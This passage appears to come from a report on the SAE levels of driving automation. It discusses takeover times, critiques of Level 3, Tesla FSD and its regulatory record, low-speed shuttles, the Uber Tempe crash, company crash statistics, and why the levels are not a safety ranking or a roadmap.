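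The analysis of the 129 studies used each study's average takeover time, so it cannot show how slow those people were. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals may have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also stress that the analysis measured takeover time rather than takeover quality.

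### From the alert to stable driving

In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who had less warning took over from the automation faster but performed worse than drivers who had more. A short takeover time may therefore show only that the driver was rushed. Drivers who had been using automation also performed worse than a control group that had not.

Suppose a Level 3 feature is driving at 70 miles per hour, or about 103 feet per second, while the user reads on her phone. Roadworks have closed her lane ahead, and the system issues a request to intervene ten seconds before the car gets there. In this invented example, the car keeps a steady speed:

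| Time after the alert | Distance traveled | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | 0 feet | Hears the alert |
| 1 second | 100 feet | Looks up from her phone |
| 3 seconds | 310 feet | Puts her hands on the wheel |
| 5 seconds | 510 feet | Takes over the steering and pedals, and the feature switches off |
| 7 seconds | 720 feet | Finishes checking her mirrors and starts to change lanes |
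| 10 seconds | 1,030 feet | Completes the lane change just as the closure begins |
| 15 seconds | 1,540 feet | May only now be watching the road as she normally would |

An experimenter might record a takeover time of three seconds here if he timed her hands, or five if he timed her first control of the car. Both times are well under the ten-second warning, yet she barely completed the lane change in time, and she would have had to brake hard if another car had been beside her.

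The last row is based on a Wizard-of-Oz study of real driving. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that drivers can take at least 15 seconds to return to their normal level of visual attention to the road. In the table, the 15 seconds start at the alert. If they start when the driver takes control, she needs even longer. She can be driving safely before then, even while looking at the road more or less than usual, but she is probably less prepared for a second surprise.

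She might also take control without realizing which parts of the driving she now has to do. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2025 on-road study by Kim and colleagues that found confusion about which mode the car was in after a transition from Level 3. If she wrongly thinks the car is still controlling its speed, she has her hands on the wheel but is not ready to brake.

### The critique of Level 3

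Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) asked what happens if the driver never responds to the request to take over. Sheridan had co-written the ten-level scale of automation in 1978. Inagaki's slides for the University of Tsukuba give the example of a system that announces it will switch off in ten seconds. At 120 kilometers per hour, the car travels 333 meters in that time, and the user has to understand the situation and take over before the ten seconds are up.

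Under the 2016 edition of J3016, a Level 3 system disengages an appropriate time after it asks the user to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan took this to mean that the system switches off even if the user has done nothing, leaving nobody driving. They compared this timed handover with a confirmed handover, in which the system switches off only after establishing that the user is driving. If the user does not respond, the system keeps driving as well as it can and tries to reach a minimal risk condition.

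Their comparison needs only four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit if the system handles the fallback, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody is driving. The expected values are:

- Timed handover: *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *c*
- Confirmed handover: *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The confirmed handover is better by (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever some users fail to respond and *b* and *c* are positive. To use invented numbers, suppose 95 percent of users take over, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 10. The timed handover is then worth 0.45 and the confirmed one 0.98.

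Inagaki and Sheridan use the same *p* for both designs, but users who know that the car will stop by itself may be less likely to respond. Even if nobody responded, the confirmed handover in the example would still be worth 0.6. A more serious problem is *b*, because the system often asks for help when it has failed or reached its limits, and it may then be bad at stopping safely. If the failure leaves it unable to do anything, the confirmed handover has no advantage.

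Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that J3016 lacked a level between 3 and 4. They proposed either adding one, based on a definition in the 2014 edition, or changing Level 3 so that the system performs the fallback when the user does not respond. They also suggested that the car could start braking gently when it asks the user to take over, which would alert her and give her more time.

The 2021 edition of J3016 does not cite the critique but partly addresses it. It allows a Level 3 car to pull onto a clear shoulder by itself, or to stop in its lane if the user does not respond, so the car doesn't have to keep going with nobody driving. But J3016 permits these designs without requiring them, so a car with neither could still be Level 3.

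The proposal for an extra level is less convincing. A feature that can always reach a minimal risk condition is already Level 4, even if it prompts the person first. A level between 3 and 4 would give the user a duty to respond even though the car can always reach that condition without her, and it is hard to see what purpose that duty would serve. Inagaki and Sheridan were right about how to design a handover, but a regulator could require the safer design without changing the levels.

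### What simulators leave out

Most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators. They let researchers stage dangerous situations safely and control exactly when an alert comes, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that simulators lack the variety of real roads and traffic. Participants also know they cannot be hurt, which may make them less careful.

These limits bias the results in different directions. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people responded faster than in simulators, so simulators may make users look too slow. But they also cite studies in which people became faster over several rides, and Zhang and colleagues found the same practice effect within experiments. A user on the road who has gone weeks without an urgent request might therefore be slower than a participant who has just had three. Short experiments also provide little evidence about whether a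 user would still be awake after two hours with nothing to do.

To get closer to real use, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into traffic jams on Dutch roads. A hidden driver controlled the car from the front, while each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and saw the road ahead on a screen. The researchers told the assessors they could look away from the road while the simulated Level 3 system was on, as long as they were ready to take over. The assessors still kept watching the traffic and anticipating problems, and the researchers concluded that this blurred the distinction between Levels 2 and 3.

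The distinction between supervising and standing ready blurred in the assessors' behavior but not in their duties, because they chose to do more than their role required, as a nervous passenger might watch the road. They were also unlikely to behave like ordinary users, because they were experts using the system for a short time, knew that the automation was simulated, and had to describe their thoughts aloud, which probably encouraged them to look at the traffic. Because they took over by pressing buttons, the experiment could not show how well they would have driven afterwards.

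Supervising and standing ready are therefore distinct duties, and people fail at them in different ways. Most of the Volvo participants supervised well enough to avoid the object, but more than a quarter did not, despite training and reminders, so it would be unwise to rely on every driver to supervise for long periods. Standing ready looks more achievable, at least for users who are awake and have enough time, although the experiments do not establish how much time is enough for nearly everyone.

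Designers also have more ways to help a Level 3 user. They can give her a longer warning, or have the car slow down and stop if she does not respond. Neither helps a Level 2 driver who is looking at a garbage bag and expects the car to steer around it, because a system that has not detected the bag cannot warn her.

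## Capable Level 2 systems and simple Level 4 shuttles on the road

Some Level 2 features now drive across whole cities, while some Level 4 shuttles follow one fixed route at about the speed of a bicycle. The shuttles have the higher level because J3016 assigns levels by role rather than ability. A driver has to watch the more capable Level 2 car, while the shuttle is supposed to manage without one. The evidence comes from company counts, regulators' files, crash investigations and a few small field studies. It is fairly good for explaining particular crashes, but much weaker for judging how well the software would drive if nobody corrected it.

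### A Level 2 system for highways and city streets

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on highways and city streets. It follows a route, changes lanes, turns at intersections and parks. Version 15 began to reach US customers on November 21, 2026. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), it is supposed to be better at detecting debris and small animals and at handling school zones, but the driver must still watch the road at all times. The driver also handles the fallback. Mundo Now's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October.

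Federal records give some idea of the errors these drivers have to catch. Ott describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into 2.9 million Teslas (*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). By December the agency was looking at 62 complaints of traffic violations, after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Many drivers who had accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

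Another NHTSA investigation, into how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and dust, began in 2024 after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. It now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA found crashes in which the warning about poor visibility came too late, and evidence that the system can fail to give one. In some incidents, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A missing warning makes the driver's job harder but does not change it, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road without waiting for alerts.

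Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from these files. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on the public page for the visibility investigation, and nearly all were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also encountered redactions when they identified three more fatal crashes in the federal records.

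XNGP, from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, is a close counterpart to FSD. It follows a route through a city, stops at traffic lights, makes turns and steers around parked vehicles, and the driver supervises it throughout. A supervising driver can have very little time to react. In March 2025, an SU7 from another Chinese company, Xiaomi, was traveling at 116 kilometers (72 miles) per hour on an expressway in Anhui province with its Level 2 feature on when it came to a lane closed for roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the car issued a warning and began to slow down, and the driver took over, as his role as the fallback required. He was too late to stop the car, which hit a concrete barrier seconds later at about 97 kilometers (60 miles) per hour, and three people died.

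### What Tesla told California's regulator

California requires a permit to test or deploy features at Level 3 and above, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wanted to know the level of City Streets, the feature that extended Tesla's system beyond highways. Tesla answered several times between November 2020 and April 2021.

Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla listed things the software could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. These limits fit the note in J3016 that describes Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection and response.

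In December, Tesla added an argument about responsibility. It expected no improvement in detection and response, or any other change, that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system" (DDT is the dynamic driving task), so the final release would still be Level 2. Electrek, which published this passage in *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, agrees that the feature's level depends on where responsibility lies, but also describes Tesla as "actively trying to avoid being regulated". Both can be true, since Tesla did leave monitoring to the driver and avoiding regulation gave it a reason to.

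The third answer came in March 2021, when DMV staff asked about Elon Musk's public prediction of Level 5 by the end of the year. According to their notes, which the California DMV (2021) later released, the Tesla engineer CJ Moore replied that the prediction did not match "engineering reality". He said Tesla was "firmly in L2" and would need something like one or two million miles per driver interaction to move to higher levels.

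J3016 contains no such ratio. Tesla could still sensibly use the ratio to decide when to stop asking drivers to watch, because a company needs some grounds for believing that its software can manage alone. But passing the mark would not change the level until Tesla also changed the driver's job. Nobody could have tested the claim at the time, either. The pilot program's 824 cars, 753 of them belonging to employees, had covered about 153,000 miles in total, which is far too few to demonstrate a rate of one interaction per million miles even if no driver had ever intervened.

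Federal officials take the same view of the feature. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA calls FSD a "partial automation system" and uses J3016's definition of the driving task. But California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announces a December 2025 ruling that Tesla broke state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. A buyer who relied on the product's name would have misunderstood her role in driving, even though Tesla had given the regulator the right level.

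### The same software without a driver

Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, in which some cars have no driver. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said these cars use the software that customers now receive as version 15. This arrangement closely resembles that of the invented company that sells one program with two manuals. A customer driving a Model Y has to watch the road, but a passenger in a Model Y taxi does not.

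NHTSA also treats the two differently. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opens a review of a complaint about the taxis, refers to their "Automated Driving System", the term that J3016 reserves for Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the newest taxis, the two-seat Cybercabs, entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, without a steering wheel or pedals. The system must therefore be doing the driving.

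Tesla's taxis may run the same software as its customers' cars, but they operate under tighter restrictions. Customers can use FSD across the country, whereas Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* describes taxis that mostly drive slowly, away from highways, and often in a small part of a city. Tesla also manages the taxis as a fleet. Elluswamy expects the first customers' cars to run without supervision around the second quarter of 2027, and only if they join that fleet and stay inside its service areas. The comparison therefore does not settle whether identical features can have different levels, but it does show that a company can remove the driver by restricting where the software works, without first improving the software.

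The early crash record of the taxis was poor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla estimates that an average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The two figures may also cover different kinds of crashes, because companies have to report even slight contact to NHTSA when an automated driving system is on. Tesla kept an employee in most of these cars at the time, so the record also doesn't measure how the software performs entirely on its own.

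Clubic reports that every Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver. A passenger who rides in both places might notice no difference in how the car drives, but in the Bay Area someone is paid to watch the road.

### Shuttles and their attendants

Low-speed shuttles are far simpler. A typical one carries about a dozen people along a route mapped in advance. It stops when something is in its way, and many models cannot steer around a parked van by themselves. Their makers usually describe them as Level 4, but most that have carried passengers on American streets had an attendant on board.

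A shuttle made by the French company Navya began running in downtown Las Vegas on November 8, 2017. It drove a 0.6-mile loop at no more than about 16 miles per hour. On the first day, the shuttle detected a truck backing into an alley ahead of it and stopped, and the attendant pressed the emergency stop button. The truck kept backing up and struck the shuttle's front corner, but nobody was hurt.

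The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop farther away. It also named a contributing factor that matters more here: the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The shuttle had no steering wheel, and the handheld controller the attendant needed to drive it was in a storage compartment. A human driver would probably have sounded the horn or backed up. The shuttle stopped, as its designers intended, but it was in the truck's path and could not move out of the way on its own.

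In February 2020, a shuttle from another French company, EasyMile, braked suddenly at about 7 miles per hour in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. This shuttle also had an attendant on board, but nobody can react fast enough to prevent a sudden stop. NHTSA then suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles across the United States.

Whether an attendant affects the level depends on what she is there to do:

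- If she greets passengers and helps with wheelchairs, she has no role in driving, and the shuttle can be Level 4.
- If the shuttle stops safely behind a parked van and she then drives it around with the controller, she is a driver for that part of the trip. The feature can still be Level 4, because it had already reached a safe stop without her.
- If she has to watch the street and press the stop button when the shuttle misses a cyclist, she is supervising. A production shuttle that always needed this would be Level 2, whatever its maker called it.

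An attendant may also supervise a Level 4 shuttle while the company is testing it, so an outside observer can't easily tell which kind of attendant is on board. In Las Vegas, the attendant seems to have been expected to perform parts of every role, without having the controller within reach. Some shuttles have later run without anyone on board, including an EasyMile vehicle on a medical campus in Toulouse. These runs make the Level 4 label much easier to believe.

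### How drivers' attention changes with use

The test-track experiments lasted half an hour, but people use Level 2 features for years. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, and ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to pick up a phone or take both hands off the wheel while Pilot Assist was on as they had been at the beginning. Ten drivers are too few for a precise figure, but the increase is consistent with people relaxing as they come to trust a system.

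In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analyzed video from 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched off Autopilot in their own cars. Drivers looked at the road less before they switched it off than afterward, when they were driving manually. Comparing the same people on the same trip is an advantage, but it leaves open whether Autopilot caused the difference, since drivers may wait for an easy stretch of road to turn it on.

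Attention reminders change what drivers do, though perhaps not as designers would like. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They set off 3,858 attention warnings in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Warnings that escalated past the first reminder became rarer after the first week. The drivers had learned to respond in time, but not necessarily to watch the road.

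Tesla interprets its own data more favorably. *Article 39*, its collection of evidence for regulators, counts 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. In the seven seconds before the change, a driver-monitoring warning had occurred in 2.5 percent of cases, or nearly 13 million, and a request to look at the road in 0.6 percent. Tesla concludes that drivers were highly attentive, but these figures measure how often the car prompted drivers, not how closely they were watching the road.

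The number also depends on how strict the monitoring is. Version 15 monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, so warnings should become rarer even if drivers pay no more attention than before. The driver's duty is the same in every profile.

### A supervisor in a car designed to need none

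On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive without anyone's help. During tests, an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had programmed the system to delay hard braking for a second to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the system was on. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg.

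The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. The software had more than five seconds to react and did not, but the company knew the software was unfinished and had assigned the operator to catch its mistakes. Her expected role during the test was much the same as a Level 2 driver's, even though the feature's intended level was higher.

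Uber had also made the operator's job harder. The NTSB named the company's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one, so there was no colleague to notice that the operator had stopped watching.

### Ability and role in one table

The rows in this table run from the least to the most varied driving. The columns show whether the operator expects somebody on board to watch the road.

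| Ability | Somebody on board must watch | Nobody on board must watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One short route at low speed | Las Vegas shuttle, as far as the attendant had to catch its errors | Toulouse shuttle |
| A mapped part of a city | Uber's test car in Tempe, and Tesla's Robotaxis in the Bay Area | Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin |
| City streets and highways in general | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and XPeng's XNGP | None of these vehicles |

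The cases don't lie along a diagonal, with simple machines on the left and capable ones on the right, as they would if ability determined role. Every row has somebody watching in at least one case, and the two systems that can drive in the most places both need a driver. Ability still sets a limit, as the empty cell shows. A machine that needs no help on 600 yards of campus road is much easier to make than one that needs none anywhere, and relabeling FSD would not move it into that cell.

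### What company figures count

Tesla says that FSD is nine times safer than a human driver. Its October 2026 report gives the average distance between major collisions over 12 months:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| Teslas with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

The last two rows differ by about a factor of three, even though FSD is switched off in both. That part of the difference must come from other things, such as the cars, the people who buy them, the roads they use or the way Tesla counts. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one, and there the advantage is three times rather than nine.

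The estimate for the average driver also has problems. Tesla divides all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. For its own cars, it counts a collision as major mainly if airbags or similar restraints went off. A car can need towing even if its airbags didn't go off, which would make the average driver look worse, but some crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the average driver look better. Tesla acknowledges that such differences could skew the estimate in either direction.

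The comparison within the fleet is better but still imperfect. Drivers decide when to turn FSD on, and they may drive manually in a snowstorm or a confusing parking lot. They also take over when the car gets into trouble. Tesla partly allows for this by counting a crash against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, but if the driver took over earlier, the crash counts as manual.

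The biggest difficulty is that a driver was present for all of these miles, so the figure of 6 million miles describes FSD and a person together. Interventions give some idea of how much the driver contributes, but Tesla does not publish their rate. It says only that version 15 improves the rate of "critical interventions" 25 times, and it does not define the term. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by Electrek that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, and so about 2,000 miles for the previous version. If those numbers are right, drivers of the previous version made about 3,000 critical interventions for every major collision. Most of those interventions probably did not prevent a serious crash, but if one in a hundred did, the software alone would have crashed about 30 times as often as the software and driver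 did together.

Phil Koopman, a researcher in automated vehicle safety, wrote about an earlier edition of these statistics that "we can conclude nothing useful" from them. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he argues that the fine print undermines the claims. He is right that we can conclude nothing useful about the software by itself. But the figures are some evidence that supervised cars do not crash at a very high rate, since such a rate would have been hard to hide over billions of miles.

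Intervention rates are even easier to misread than collision rates, because nervous drivers intervene unnecessarily and complacent ones fail to intervene when they should. If drivers trust a new version of the software more, they will intervene less, and the rate will improve even if the software hasn't.

Shuttles have the opposite problem, because they drive so little. One that averages 8 miles per hour for ten hours a day covers 80 miles. It would need more than 22 years of daily service to cover the distance that, by Tesla's estimate, an average American drives between major collisions. A perfect record after a year is therefore very little evidence that a shuttle drives safely, and an attendant may have stepped in to keep the record perfect.

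Better data would fix many of these faults but would still not establish any system's level. Suppose Tesla published an audited log of every intervention, and it showed that version 15 needed help once in 50,000 miles. The figure Moore gave the DMV was 20 to 40 times as many miles between interventions, so Tesla would have good reason to keep the driver watching the road. If the log instead showed one intervention in two million miles, Tesla could let the driver read, which might make the feature Level 3. It could also change nothing and leave the feature at Level 2, and the driver would have to learn from Tesla's instructions which it had chosen.

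## Reading the levels as a safety ranking or a roadmap

SAE International does not rank a Level 4 shuttle that follows one street above a Level 2 car that can drive across a city. Many people, though, read the levels as a safety ranking, in which a higher level means a safer or better car, or as a roadmap, in which carmakers work their way up from 0 to 5. Surveys and documents show how people understand the levels, and what companies have sold is a good test of the roadmap reading, but none of this evidence measures safety.

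### What SAE International says about the order

SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only labels, like those of bus routes, and don't rank the levels the way places in a race rank runners. It says that the levels imply no hierarchy of merit, technological sophistication or order of deployment.

The SAE standard bans both fractional and qualified levels because they would blur the strict division of work that each level stands for. A driver either has to watch the road or doesn't, so knowing that her car is at Level 2.5 wouldn't help her.

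Carmakers qualify the levels anyway. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) found the company's MB.Drive Assist Pro impressive for a "Level 2++" system. He liked being able to nudge the car through situations that other systems would handle badly. The plus signs presumably mean that the system can do more than most Level 2 features. But the driver's job is the same as at plain Level 2, and the label might make her think she is almost allowed to look away.

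### Where the opposite reading comes from

The levels are easy to mistake for a ranking. They are numbered from 0 to 5, and the names of the last four (partial, conditional, high and full) sound like successive improvements. J3016 itself uses terms that imply rank, such as "advanced levels", the "lower two" and the "upper three", and it refers to features being "demoted". Its headings offer "category" as an alternative to "level", but hardly anyone seems to use that term.

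The ambiguity dates from the first edition of J3016, in 2014. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a two-sided summary of that edition, describes "a step-wise progression through the levels" on one side and says on the other that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". These statements are compatible if "progression" means only that each level adds something to the one before, but a reader could easily take it for a plan. Mass Transit's *Levels of Driving Automation as Defined by SAE International Standard J3016* (2017) repeated the phrase "step-wise progression" for people who run buses and trains, and it is still in the 2021 edition of J3016.

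Even specialists describe the order of the levels differently. Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, wrote that higher numbers indicate "more capable" technology. In a nearly identical passage, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* says that they indicate more "control authority" and adds that higher levels are not necessarily safer. PAVE's version is better because a shuttle can have full authority over its driving on one street and still be much less capable than a supervised car.

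J3016 distinguishes Level 4 from Level 5 by operational design domain. A Consumer Reports guide makes a plainer mistake when it says the only difference is that people cannot take control at Level 5. A Level 5 car may have a steering wheel for people who like to drive, and a Level 4 shuttle may have none.

### What people understand from the names and definitions

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 drivers online in July 2018 for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. For each of six kinds of automation, participants read a name and a definition, then ticked which of four tasks they would still have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. They got a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank. The researchers showed SAE's wording to 111 participants and their own simpler wording to the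 other 181.

| SAE's name | Simpler name | Score with the simpler wording, out of 4 | Score with SAE's wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No driving automation | Intervention technology | 3.05 | Higher |
| Driver assistance | Assisted driving | 3.52 | Lower |
| Partial driving automation | Supervised driving | 2.65 | No clear difference |
| Conditional driving automation | Self-driving test vehicle | 2.53 | Lower |
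| High driving automation | Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | Higher |
| Full driving automation | Driverless | 3.06 | No clear difference |

The average score was 2.77, which shows little understanding, since tossing a coin for each task would give an average of 2. The simpler wording did not reliably help. The score of 1.62 is below chance, but the wording of the question may partly explain it. The definition described technology that does all of the driving in limited conditions, "e.g., highway only", so a participant who ticked "steer" may reasonably have been thinking of the roads before and after the highway.

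The participants were also unusual: they were recruited through Massachusetts Institute of Technology websites and were in their early sixties on average. A bigger limitation here is that they saw names and definitions but no level numbers. The survey shows that people find the roles hard to work out from SAE's wording, but it didn't test whether they think Level 4 is safer than Level 3. To test for that kind of misreading, a researcher could give everyone the same description of a car, label it "Level 2" for some participants and "Level 4" for others, and ask how safe it is and whether the driver must watch the road.

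Because participants did best near the two ends of the scale, Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would answer the question that matters most to a person behind the wheel. But neither label fits the fallback-ready user at Level 3, who isn't driving but can't sleep as a rider could. The simpler wording had already left this user out, since it replaced Level 3 with a test vehicle that professionals supervise.

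### Criticism of the levels as a story about progress

Stayton and Stilgoe, who study technology and society, argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) that the levels make progress look like a straight line toward more autonomy, and that this serves developers better than the public. They draw on the history of the levels and on three years of working with and interviewing developers. They want people to ask where and under what conditions a vehicle works. For example, Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport, which run separately from other traffic, are both Level 4 but have little else in common.

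J3016 already addresses this example, because SAE International asks for the operational design domain along with the level. Stayton and Stilgoe would reply that people leave the domain out, and that a numbered scale encourages this. They are probably right, because a headline has room for "Level 4" but not for a list of roads, speeds and weather.

Their best evidence that people read the levels as a roadmap comes from the industry. They report that people commonly express surprise that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4, because of the problems of handing control back to a person. This wouldn't surprise anyone who thought of the levels as unordered labels.

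Hopkins and Schwanen (2021), in *Talking about automated vehicles*, argue that the levels have "performative" effects, meaning that they help shape what they describe. If a government sets target dates for Levels 3 and 4 and offers grants to meet them, companies organize their research around those dates, and the levels become a roadmap because everyone treats them as one. Hopkins and Schwanen also object that engineers and other experts have dominated the discussion, and call for accounts that pay more attention to particular places and to society.

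Interviews and documents can show that people talk about the levels as steps, but they are weaker evidence that the numbers caused people to talk this way. Engineers who wanted to build a driverless car would probably have talked about progress toward one even if SAE International had labeled the levels with letters or colors.

### What companies have built

If the levels were a roadmap, we would expect companies to go through them in order. Few have done so:

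| Company | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo | Went straight to Level 4 taxis, without selling features at lower levels |
| Navya and EasyMile | Built shuttles they described as Level 4 from the start |
| Tesla | Went from Level 2 to driverless taxis without selling a Level 3 feature |
| Mercedes-Benz | Sold Level 3, dropped it from its flagship in favor of Level 2, and is testing Level 4 |
| BMW | Sold Level 3 from 2024 to mid-2026, then returned to Level 2 |
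| Stellantis | Announced Level 3 in 2025 and shelved it before selling any |
| Changan | Has a Level 3 pilot, and plans mass production in 2027 and Level 4 operations in 2028 |

In Japan in 2021, Honda released what it called the first certified Level 3 car. The Next Web complained at the time that the levels had turned development into a race, and that nobody was responsible for deciding which level a car had reached.

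The Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, reached American drivers in 2023. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. They could look at their phones, but electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) notes that they had to be ready to take over within ten seconds.

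Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026. InsideEVs quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers, and that it expected a more useful one in two or three years. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

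The robotaxi is based on the S-Class, and NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software, has announced an "L4-ready" version of the new model. So the S-Class has lost its Level 3 feature, gained a Level 2 one, and is supposedly ready for Level 4. These changes are easy to understand if each level is a separate product with its own costs and customers, but not if the levels are stages on a roadmap.

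BMW's experience was similar. It withdrew its Level 3 feature, Personal Pilot, which had been an option on some 7 Series cars. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* gives a price of about 146,000 Czech crowns, or roughly 6,000 euros, and says the feature worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 kilometers (37 miles) per hour. BMW's Level 2 highway assistant works hands-free at up to 130 kilometers (81 miles) per hour, but the driver has to watch the road. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW blamed weak demand for the withdrawal and is still developing Level 3.

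Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready to deploy. It later shelved the system, and 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes the decision to cost, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

These withdrawals don't prove that Level 3 is a dead end. Companies rarely admit that a product wasn't good enough, so their explanations deserve some skepticism, and a cheaper system that worked at highway speed might sell well. China's industry ministry, meanwhile, approved two Level 3 sedans in December 2025. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes a Changan limited to 50 kilometers per hour in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 on three routes in Beijing.

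These approvals fell short of a full commercial launch. In February 2026, a Changan manager said in AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* that only pilot operators could run the cars and consumers could book rides but not buy the cars. By October, the ministry was working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen hopes to start delivering Level 3 cars in China in the second half of 2027.

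Changan comes closest to following the levels in order. Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026) reports the Changan general manager's plan for Level 3 in 2027 and Level 4 in 2028. A company can use the levels as a roadmap, and experience with one level may help it build the next. But Waymo shows that a company doesn't have to follow that order, and BMW shows that a company can reach a level and then decide that the previous one was a better business.

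### What a safety comparison would need

The safety reading is harder to test, because features at different levels work in different places. Suppose a Level 2 feature works in freeway jams and on city streets, and a Level 3 feature works only in jams. These crash counts are invented:

| | Level 2 feature | Level 3 feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway jams | 20 crashes in 100 million miles | 30 crashes in 100 million miles |
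| City streets | 900 crashes in 900 million miles | Does not work there |
| All driving | 0.92 crashes per million miles | 0.30 crashes per million miles |

A company selling the Level 3 feature could truthfully advertise that it crashes a third as often. But in jams, the only place where both features work, it crashed 50 percent more. A fair comparison would therefore need three things to match:

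- **Roads.** Both features should be driving in the same kind of traffic, at similar speeds and in similar weather, with similar cars and drivers.
- **Exposure.** The researcher should count the miles driven with each feature on, plus a period after it hands over. If a Level 3 user gets ten seconds to take over and crashes two seconds later, leaving that crash out would flatter the feature.
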